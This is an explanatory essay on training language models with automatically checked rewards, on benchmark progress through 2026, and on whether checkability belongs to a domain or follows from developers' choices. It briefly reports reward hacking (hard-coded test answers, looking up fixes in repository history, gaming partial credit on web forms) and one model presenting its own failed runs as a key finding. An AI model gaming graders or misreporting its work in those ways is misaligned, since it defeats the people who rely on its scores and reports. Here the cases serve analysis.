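# Why AI improves fastest where answers can be checked: the nature of the domain or the choices of developers

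## How does training on checkable answers work?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by scoring its attempts at tasks and changing the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Since late 2024, the developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have put a great deal of effort into a version of RL in which the score comes from checking the answer. For example, a program may compare a number with an answer key or run a piece of code to see whether it works. Most of the early tasks came from mathematics and code, which are also the areas where the models have improved fastest.

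RL comes after pretraining, a longer stage in which a developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of mostly human writing. The pretrained model can imitate almost any kind of text, including worked solutions to problems, but pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is correct.

The parts of the RL stage have roughly standard names. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for the research institute Epoch AI, describe a task as a prompt plus a grader. The grader, which can be a program, a person or another model, assigns the score. The environment consists of the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and whatever determines their effects. In one of their examples, the environment supplies an operating system and the files of a code repository with a bug in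 it, the prompt is an instruction to fix the bug, and the grader runs the repository's tests. In another, the model uses a copy of the rental site Airbnb to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in some city on given dates. Most mathematics problems hardly need an environment, since the model uses no tools.

Training follows the same loop for every task. The model makes several attempts, the grader scores each one, and an update adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The loop then repeats, often reusing the same tasks many times.

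### A check in place of a preference

Developers were already using RL on language models before 2024, but they graded answers differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, records which answer people preferred, and trains a second model to predict such preferences. This reward model then supplies the score. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost. That request has no answer key, and a score has to weigh clarity, accuracy and completeness, so the developer relies on learned preferences. By contrast, if the request is for the sum of all primes below 20, the grader extracts the final number from the response and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. If the request is for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers,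 the grader runs the function on a few inputs and returns 1 if every output is right.

A reward model is a learned estimate of what people like, and sometimes a fairly indirect one. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the paper on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. The preferences came from an earlier DeepSeek model, which compared each pair four times.

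RL with a direct check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Tülu 3* for the final stage of a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the RLHF set-up but replaced the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for anything else. About half of their roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems, and the rest were instructions with a constraint that a program can test. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, their 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6%, and their 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. The check alone worked better than the check combined with the reward model's score.

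The method was almost called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". Lambert explains that this name would have been slightly wrong, because many checkable tasks have no single true answer. For example, any number of different programs can pass the same tests. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner distinguishes between having a right answer and being easy to check. Whether a certain reaction pathway produces a certain substance has a definite answer, but someone has to run an experiment to find it. A poem that must obey a list of constraints has no single right answer, but it is easy to check whether it meets them.

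### From a training recipe to an industry habit

The idea predates its name, and Lambert traces it to work from 2022 and 2023 that trained models on correctness signals. The first large deployment came two months before Tülu 3, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model that learned through large-scale RL to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o, and its accuracy kept rising as OpenAI used more computing power for RL. In an early sign of uneven improvement, the announcement also reported that human raters preferred a preview version of o1 to GPT-4o by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some natural-language tasks.

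OpenAI withheld most of the details, but DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025. To train a first model, R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues took a pretrained model, skipped the usual fine-tuning on example solutions, and applied RL with rule-based checks of the answer and its format. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, its responses grew longer, and it began to re-examine its own steps and try alternatives without being explicitly taught to.

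Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, reports that essentially every major developer released a reasoning variant of its model after R1. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a year-end review that Willison (2025) quotes, called RLVR the de facto new major stage of training. Karpathy wrote that it offered so much capability per dollar that it "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining".

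### One update, worked through

A score has to become a change in the model somehow. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, proximal policy optimization, trains an additional model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt ought to score, and then favours attempts that beat the estimate. GRPO drops the additional model. It has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

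$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If a model attempts one problem eight times and gets it right twice, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right attempt gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The update then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

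Here is how the advantages move with the number of right attempts:

| Right attempts out of 8 | Mean score | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none right | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none wrong |

Training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a routine one. The scale of the reward doesn't matter. For example, *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0, and the advantages are identical.

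The signal is also crude because, when only the final answer is checked, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. A pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem, and it takes many attempts to distinguish the useful steps from the rest. GRPO also limits how far one update can shift the model. At a typical setting, if a token had a 1% chance of appearing, raising that chance above 1.2% adds nothing more to the training objective.

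### Why a task has to be solvable some of the time

In the first and last rows of the table, the eight attempts either all fail or all succeed. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This happens even with a perfect grader, because the update depends on differences in reward between attempts.

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. They count in such large groups because a model that solves a task 2% of the time has about a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. The chance rises to 73% with 64 attempts and 92% with 128.

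*DAPO* discards dead groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of tasks with mixed results. Adding this step raised the model's AIME score from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any step added. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, the hardest tasks are the most likely to produce no successes, so the filter shifts training towards problems of medium difficulty. It therefore makes more attempts at the hard ones. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds that on hard tasks, filtering amplifies the push away from wrong attempts much more than the push towards the rare right ones, so the model mostly learns which failures to avoid.

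This requirement means that a better grader would not help in a field where a model never succeeds. It probably also explains some of the timing. According to Lambert, multiple sources suggest that RL for reasoning only became viable with the leading models from about 2024 onwards. R1-Zero's starting model scored 15.6% on the AIME before any RL, and Guo and colleagues credit the large amount of mathematics and code in its pretraining data for its ability to produce plausible candidate solutions.

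### People's time or computing power

R1-Zero's training run used about 5.3 million graded attempts, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps. The run took roughly 198 hours on 512 graphics processors.

If people had graded the attempts at five minutes each, a low estimate given that a response could run to tens of thousands of tokens, the work would have taken about 440,000 hours, or 220 years for one full-time grader. Keeping pace with the actual run would have taken more than 2,200 people working around the clock. Toner points out that with human graders, a model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay people to check, and harder tasks require more specialised graders. With an automatic grader, the main limit is computing power, which the leading companies were already buying in bulk.

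Automatic checks can still be slow. Guo and colleagues did little RL on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long, and they say this is why R1 barely improved on its predecessor in that area.

But a reward model is also automatic, and it can score a poem or a business plan as easily as a sum. The problem with using one for everything is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. If the grader tests the Fibonacci function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10, a program that only lists the answers 0, 1 and 55 passes every test, and RL reinforces it just as it would a real solution.

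Learned graders are more open to this kind of exploitation. When Guo and colleagues trained against their helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. They used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage, and did not use reward models to score reasoning tasks. Lambert considers models robust to this sort of over-optimisation when the check is an answer match or a unit test. That seems about right for matching a number against a key, but too optimistic for code. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one described models looking up the fix in a repository's later history.

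Given all this, it is unsurprising that developers started with mathematics and code, but it is less clear what made those fields available. DeepSeek's checks covered only part of mathematics, but they also covered a good deal of natural science. Its training data had 26,000 mathematics questions but no proofs, because Guo and colleagues found it difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. It also had 22,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly in chemistry, biology and physics, which a program can mark as easily as a sum.

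Mathematics and code may lead AI progress because they are checkable by nature, in a way that law, medicine or management will never be. If so, money spent on graders in other fields will buy much less improvement. Or they may lead because answer keys and test suites already existed or were cheap to make, in which case other fields will follow once someone does the same work for them.

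## Are mathematics and code really improving faster than other work?

In 2026, AI models went from solving hard exam problems in mathematics to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

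Scores on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems with known answers, rose just as abruptly. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, expected AI to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's September model, reports 98% on the hardest tier.

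Software has also improved quickly, though models still have much room to improve on the harder tests. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems, Todd expected models to score 23% by the end of 2026, but they reached 53% a year early. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests fixing problems in real code repositories, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% in June 2026, compared with 69.2% for the company's Opus 4.8, according to figures that CodingFleet reproduces. The same model scored only 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond, a harder coding test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Vellum lists a score of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 in September.

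### Scores outside mathematics and code

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, such as product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and web apps. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours (Brand and Burnham, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, 2026). Human evaluators do all the grading by comparing the AI's work with the professional's, and the headline score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The newest results come from the model comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November 2026.

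GDPval, from OpenAI, tests AI on tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing that would take a professional about a day. Experts compare the AI's output with a person's and choose the one they prefer or call a tie.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on their own organisation's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. They marked the results against a rubric listing the criteria an employee's work would have to meet. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means the bots and the professionals did equally well.

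| Test | Earlier result | Latest result | Grader | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40%, end of 2025 | 94%, September 2026 | Program, using a known answer | Todd |
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2%, Opus 4.8 | 80.3%, June 2026 | Test suite | CodingFleet |
| GDPval | – | 74% wins or ties, February 2026 | Experts comparing two outputs | Brand and Burnham |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, late 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | People comparing two outputs | Center for AI Safety; Anthropic |
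| Epoch's own work | – | 65% of criteria, October 2026 | Rubric | Hong and colleagues |
| Forecasting | −20.03, second quarter of 2025 | −0.26, summer 2026 | Events | Wilson |

The GDPval figure is old because OpenAI reported no result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version, on which Fable 5.1 scored 130 points higher than Fable 5. If the points work like chess ratings, the newer model should win about 68% of comparisons with the older one. But a model judges the comparisons, and they include no human work, so the result doesn't measure how either model compares with a professional.

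Writing has no good number at all. GDPval includes a lot of it, but mixes it with research and the use of office software.

### Level and pace

The percentages in the table can't be compared directly, because the tests differ in difficulty. In February 2026 the best GDPval score was 74%, while the best FrontierMath score a few weeks earlier had been 40%. This doesn't show that AI was better at office work than at mathematics, since GDPval uses tasks from an ordinary day's work and FrontierMath uses problems that very few people could solve. A test's makers can set the score almost anywhere by choosing how hard the tasks are. The best model scored only 12% on the test introduced in November by *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which covers 11 specialised fields, including software engineering.

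It is better to compare AI with people who do the work. By that measure, mathematics does seem to have a large lead. In the same autumn that AI was solving open problems, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard for an Epoch employee. The failures in the October round were fairly basic. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under study. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's house style, produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

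The contrast can also appear within one piece of work. In August 2026, the forecaster behind the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored ten predictions made that January. One was that AI had about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish. By August, AI agents had found machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. But several people replied that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. The forecaster also considers the agents' writing poor, and left the prediction as ambiguous. Overall, no AI had organised a wedding, and video and logistics were roughly in line with the January predictions, but mathematics was well ahead of them.

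The usual story holds up less well for the pace of improvement. Todd notes that on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. One rough way to allow for this is to convert each score $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$. When the FrontierMath score rose from 40% to 94%, the odds of solving a problem rose from 0.67 to 15.7, a 23-fold increase in eight or nine months. The Remote Labor Index score rose from 4.2% in February 2026 to 41.3% in November, which raised the odds from 0.044 to 0.70, a 16-fold increase in nine months.

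These numbers are weak evidence. Odds change faster on a test whose tasks are similarly difficult, and nobody has measured how the two tests compare in that respect. The set-up for the Remote Labor Index has also improved. Brand and Burnham report that the first evaluations gave a model one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July 2026 the limit was 24 hours, and a second agent criticised each deliverable before submission. But an early round of these upgrades was already in place when Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, so the longer time limit probably explains little of the later rise.

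Some other areas seem to have sped up even more. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that relative capability on an index of robot control rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous twelve months. Playground judges that robot skill is now improving faster than coding. In forecasting, bots trailed professionals by a statistically significant margin in mid-2025, but by summer 2026 the difference was well within what chance could produce.

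Robot control and forecasting have results that someone can check, though neither is mathematics or code. A robot either puts the object in the box or doesn't, and a forecast question eventually resolves. These cases therefore count against the idea that mathematics and code are special, but not against the idea that checkability matters. The Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with the second idea, because judging a floor plan or an animation takes a person with some expertise. Scale AI, which sells training data and helped create the index, instead used it to support that idea. The abstract of its conference talk *New Frontier of AI* contrasts rapid gains where correctness is easy to check with limited progress where it isn't, and cites an automation rate of about 2.5%, which is now out of date.

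The low early scores may also reflect poor visual perception more than the difficulty of checking the work. On a separate test of agents that work with images, the same abstract attributes 70–80% of failures to visual perception, and most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index involve images. Between Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, scores rose from 17.9% to 41.3% on the index, from 44.8% to 73.4% on a test of reading charts, and from 27.6% to 64.9% on simulated robot tasks. Better vision may have contributed to all three gains, but it can't be the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra reads charts almost as well as Fable 5.2, at 71.0%, yet completes only 20.8% of the freelance projects.

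### Tests made where grading is cheap

All of these figures come from tests, and tests are much easier to build when answers are easy to grade. Hong and colleagues list this among the reasons benchmark scores have outpaced AI's economic effects. They add that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests.

The problem affects software too, even though it supplies many of the standard examples of checkable work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, discusses a chart from the evaluation group METR that tracks the length of software task that models can complete. Lee objects that METR, like most benchmark makers, uses tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. A programmer's actual work is often less clearly defined. Tasks depend on one another, other people have to be consulted, and the goal may be undecided or change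 halfway through. Colleagues may also disagree about whether the finished work is any good.

A sample without such tasks will overstate how well a model does the whole job, and Lee expects the error to grow. An hour-long task can be fairly tidy, but a month-long one almost always involves other people and changing goals. Longer tasks are also expensive to include. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long a task takes a person, so a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and an experienced programmer would have to agree to take a month off for it. Employers also struggle to judge human performance on this kind of work.

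So part of code's apparent lead is probably limited to tidy coding tasks. METR found that maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a predecessor of SWE-bench Pro. Scores on a benchmark that covered everything a software engineer does in a month might look more like those for Epoch's research work.

The tests of professional work have the same bias in a weaker form. The Remote Labor Index leans heavily towards multimedia because, as Brand and Burnham note, it only includes projects whose output an evaluator can judge by looking or listening. Both it and GDPval give the model all the necessary information in one fixed prompt, so they don't test whether it can find out what a client wants or adapt when that changes. GDPval's 74% therefore suggests that models can match professionals on self-contained office tasks, but it is little evidence of how well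 they would do the rest of the job. The forecaster at Planned Obsolescence also acknowledges choosing milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

The direction of the bias is harder to determine in fields with no good tests, where progress may be slow, or fast but unrecorded. Automated grading would make more tests affordable, but when the Center for AI Safety tried it, the AI model used as a judge overstated the success rates of two newer models by a factor of two to three.

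Scoring can also hide progress on a task that a test does include. The Remote Labor Index, for example, gives no credit for a floor plan that is almost good enough.

### One task, twelve models

An experiment from August 2026 shows how much this can matter. A researcher gave 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each at reproducing an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*. That 2018 paper, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, proposed that people could supervise AI systems by having them argue against each other.

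In the original experiment, the judge is a small neural network that learns to recognise a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two debaters can see the whole image. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they take turns revealing pixels until the judge has seen six and picks a winner. Without any training, the debaters choose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a game and favours the moves that tend to turn out well. A correct reproduction therefore needs a judge that works on sparse pixels and a search that plays the game properly.

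The researcher wrote a list of 14 requirements for a correct implementation and counted how many each attempt met. The attempts improved in recognisable stages:

- GPT-3 started on a digit classifier and quickly lost its way.
- GPT-3.5 defined the classifier correctly, but then failed to train it on sparse pixels, had the debaters play at random, or made some other conceptual mistake.
- GPT-4 still got neither the judge nor the game right, and GPT-4 Turbo filled in the hardest parts with placeholder functions.
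- GPT-4o either used placeholders as well or got the search wrong.
- o1 was the first to build a genuine search and debate protocol, in one of its three attempts.
- GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly right but contained subtle errors. In one case a missing minus sign on the liar's turns made the two debaters cooperate.
- From GPT-5 onwards most attempts substantially reproduced the experiment, and all three of GPT-5.6's did.

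Attempts at reproduction met more of the requirements from GPT-3.5 onwards, about three years before the pass/fail result changed. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, so the ability seems to arrive all at once if attempts are graded only as correct or incorrect.

Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. Suppose a model meets each of the 14 requirements with probability $q$, independently of the others. It then meets all of them with probability $q^{14}$. At $q = 0.7$, the model meets about ten requirements on average but meets all 14 only 0.7% of the time. At 0.9 it meets them all 23% of the time, and at 0.95, 49% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, but steady improvement on individual requirements can still leave the rate of complete success near zero for a while and then raise it quickly.

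The researcher also concluded that the obstacle to training had been the quality of the attempts rather than the task itself. In 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for verifiable rewards, because the attempts were so bad that a check could barely have distinguished between them. Once models could produce partial implementations, the same list of requirements separated better attempts from worse ones. This fits with RL's need for differences in score within a group. If three attempts meet four, six and nine requirements, a model can learn from them even though all three fail outright.

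For this task the conclusion seems right. The 2018 paper determined what counted as a correct reproduction, and that standard did not change between GPT-3 and GPT-5.6. But the evidence is 36 attempts at one task, which is mostly code. The list was also written afterwards, by someone who could already see what a good solution looked like. That matters less here than it might elsewhere, because a careful reader of the paper could have written much the same list in 2023.

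A larger worry is that the result may not apply to the tasks people usually mean when they call research hard to verify. Hong and colleagues warn that their score of 65% may reflect success on the easier criteria, since models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. A score that counts the criteria met can rise for years while models still fail the most important ones. Graders can also check a reproduction against the published original, but they have no such reference for a new research idea, and experienced researchers may disagree about which of two ideas is better. It is much less clear what the equivalent of the 14 requirements would be for a good idea, or whether anyone could write them down before knowing how the idea turned out.

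## What would make checkability a property of the domain, and what would make it a choice?

Nobody has a checklist for good research ideas, either because one can't be written or because no one has yet done the work. The same two explanations are possible for most fields where AI lags behind mathematics and code.

If checkability is a property of the domain, features of the task determine whether a grader can score attempts cheaply and accurately. Some tasks have an intrinsic limit on checking, one that spending more on graders can't remove. For example, if an outcome takes ten years to appear, a bigger budget won't make it appear sooner.

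Under the choice explanation, mathematics and code lead because people had already built checks there, or because developers decided to build them there first. Checks such as answer keys, test suites and libraries of formal proofs exist only because someone built them.

Both explanations can be partly true. A developer may choose mathematics precisely because graders are cheap to build there. So it is more useful to ask how much a good grader would cost in each field, and whether in some fields no amount of money would produce one.

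### The conditions for easy checking

The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a blunt version of the domain argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but anyone can quickly tell whether it works. The difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one is called the generation-verification gap. Toner notes that people rely on this gap all the time, as when managers evaluate work they couldn't have done themselves.

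According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Being verifiable, in this sense, consists of five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
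- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Graded reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Wei's main reason is that when these conditions hold, a developer can update the model many times and each update carries a lot of information. Wei also points out that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the sample contains almost no hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. As Wei notes, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular.

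Karpathy took a similar position in November 2025, in a post called *Verifiability*. Karpathy argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify the work as a set of rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. For today's AI, Karpathy thinks the best predictor is whether a model can practise the work. Practice requires an environment that is resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one). Where these conditions are missing, Karpathy expects models to gain a skill only by imitating people or as a lucky side effect of other training.

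Two of these conditions largely restate Wei's, but resettability is an addition. A model can try to fix the same bug a thousand times from the same starting point, but a negotiator can't start over with someone who remembers the first offer.

### Which conditions can money change?

Objective truth seems to be the hardest condition for developers to create, but it matters less than one might expect. Toner's example of a constrained poem has no single right answer, yet it would suit this kind of training much better than Toner's chemical synthesis example, which has a definite one. Toner suspects that developers ignore such poems because few people want them, which would make them a small example of a checkable task neglected by choice.

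Where people do disagree about the right answer, more information sometimes settles the matter and sometimes doesn't. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives this distinction a mathematical form. Let $X$ be the prompt and $Y$ the output that the user wants. $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before anyone sees the prompt, and $I(X;Y)$ is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. The most reliable possible model then has a ceiling of

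$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}, \qquad 1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

Here $\delta_r$ is the resolvable gap, which extra information could close, and $\delta_u$ is the subjective gap, which nothing could close.

Suppose a client will accept exactly one of eight logo designs, all equally likely at first, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. The prompt rules out four designs, which removes 1 bit. The company's brand guidelines, which the model hasn't seen, would rule out two more and remove another bit. The choice between the last two depends on the client's taste that day. The model can therefore resolve at most 1/3 of the original uncertainty. Giving it the guidelines would raise that ceiling to 2/3, and further spending would not raise it any more.

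Majumdar classifies formal proofs and fully specified code as having no gap, medical diagnosis and vaguely specified code as having a resolvable gap, and creative writing and open-ended advice as having a subjective gap. Paying for the missing tests, documents or measurements can close a resolvable gap. But even a large subjective gap doesn't necessarily make work hard to grade. A model may be unable to guess which logo a client wants, but the client can look at two finished logos and choose one in seconds.

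Majumdar also notes that the leading models have similar scores on most writing benchmarks, well below the maximum, whereas on the mathematics benchmarks where their scores are similar, they are close to perfect. Majumdar takes this as a sign that writing has a subjective gap. However, the measure compares the best score with the fifth best, so it shows that the top models are similar, not that they have reached a ceiling. The same pattern would appear if every developer had neglected writing.

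Speed is easier to achieve, provided that the slow work can be done in advance. Wei considers this one of the most important facts about checking, and gives answer keys and test cases as the main examples. Preparation sometimes helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones is enough to check the obvious answers, but someone still has to look up the rest.

*Rethinking Verifiability* extends this argument to mathematics. Without the answer key, no program can mark a competition problem, and checking a solution is almost as hard as finding it. So competition problems, the standard example of a naturally checkable task, are checkable only because someone has already solved them. By contrast, a program can check any Sudoku solution using only the grid and the rules. A constructed check can still help beyond the problems it covers, because the developer needs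 the key only during training, and the model can then apply what it learned to problems without one.

Preparation doesn't speed up checking when the slow part comes after the answer. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a few seconds to propose and years to test. A rich developer could solve the problem of scale by testing a thousand diets at once, but each trial would still take years. Engineering is somewhere in between. As *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) points out, checking a design can require an expensive solver or a slow simulator, and more computing power should help with both.

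AI developers can also choose to make checks less noisy, though this can take a lot of work. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The review discarded 68.3% of the tasks, leaving only about 540, even though code is supposed to come with checks.

How much does noise matter? *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) includes a simple model of the loss. Suppose that the quality of a model's attempts follows a bell curve, and that the grader's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with quality. If a developer takes the highest-scoring of $N$ attempts, its true quality will on average be

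$$\rho \times \mathbb{E}[\text{max}_N]$$

standard deviations above the mean, where $\mathbb{E}[\text{max}_N]$ is what a perfect grader would achieve. With 4,096 attempts, a perfect grader picks one that is about 3.6 standard deviations above average. A grader with a correlation of 0.5 achieves about 1.8, which a perfect grader could match with only 18 attempts or so. That is a big waste of computing power, but it isn't fatal.

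The calculation assumes that the correlation stays fixed, but it may change in training because the model learns to produce whatever the grader overrates. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* therefore also requires a verifier to be robust under optimisation, so that a model trained against it can't systematically earn reward for false claims. It argues that only formally grounded domains, such as proofs, running programs and games, have such verifiers today. On this view, human raters, reward models and model judges all fail under enough optimisation.

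That is probably the best argument for the domain explanation, but the line between formal and informal domains is less clear than it suggests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that a program can check something perfectly and still be easy to game, because what it checks may not be the goal. It rates this risk as small for math problems with exact answers but large for filling in web forms, even though a program can check the form's final state. Models learn to collect points for individual fields and review steps instead of completing the task properly.

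The web forms also show a drawback of Wei's fifth condition, graded reward. Developers can usually add partial credit, and it helps when a model would otherwise never score, but each new way to earn points also gives the model another way to cheat. Wei suggests that a developer can get a graded score from right-or-wrong marks by averaging over many problems. This gives a smooth measure of the model, but the condition requires ranking attempts at the same problem, and the average doesn't help to rank two that both failed.

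Developers can also often pay for a way to restart a task from the same point, because they can make many copies of a website or an office computer. They can't copy a patient or a housing market, and training in a simulation of either is limited by how accurate the simulation is.

### Is checking always easier than producing?

The idea that checking is easier than producing often comes from computer science, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. For many of these problems, solutions seem very hard to find. But NP includes only problems with quick checks by definition, so it is not evidence that checking is easy in general.

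Outside NP, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that halts, which means that it eventually stops instead of running forever. A program that prints one word and ends will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

The usual reply is that the comparison is unfair, because the producer has to write only one program while the checker has to handle every possible program. In practice, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt, or ask for a proof.

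The same answer can be hard or easy to check, depending on the evidence its producer supplies with it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes. Someone who receives only the product will find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, because the known general methods amount to factoring it. If they also receive the two primes, they can quickly test that each is prime and multiply them to check the product.

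This reply somewhat supports the explanation based on developers' choices. How hard a task is to check depends partly on what the grader accepts, and a developer can require work in a form that is easier to check. But the grader will then reject some good solutions that come without evidence.

Answers are harder to check when their producer is dishonest. Someone might write a program that obviously seems to halt but contains a trick that makes it run forever. RL can push a model toward such tricks without anyone intending it, since it reinforces whatever gets a high score. Optimists answer that a second model can look for tricks, and that a specific flaw is much easier to confirm once someone has pointed it out. This seems right, but a developer usually wants to know that no serious flaws remain, and confirming one flaw is little evidence about whether there are others.

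Logic sets some limits that no amount of time or computing power can remove. *An Unverifiable World* gives the example of antivirus software. Determining whether a program will do something harmful reduces to the halting problem, so no antivirus product can reliably detect every malicious program. At best, people can check a limited number of cases or restrict the programs to a simpler kind.

But people still buy antivirus software, because catching most malicious programs is useful. Similarly, a grader used in training only has to be right often enough about the attempts a model actually makes. It doesn't matter if the grader would fail on some program that nobody will ever write. So the halting problem is a good argument against the claim that checking is always easier, but it is a poor way to predict which jobs AI will learn.

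### Different ways to be hard to check

Hard-to-check tasks have at least four different problems, though people often talk as if they shared only one. Money helps with some of these problems much more than others.

| Difficulty | Example | What a developer can buy | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|---|
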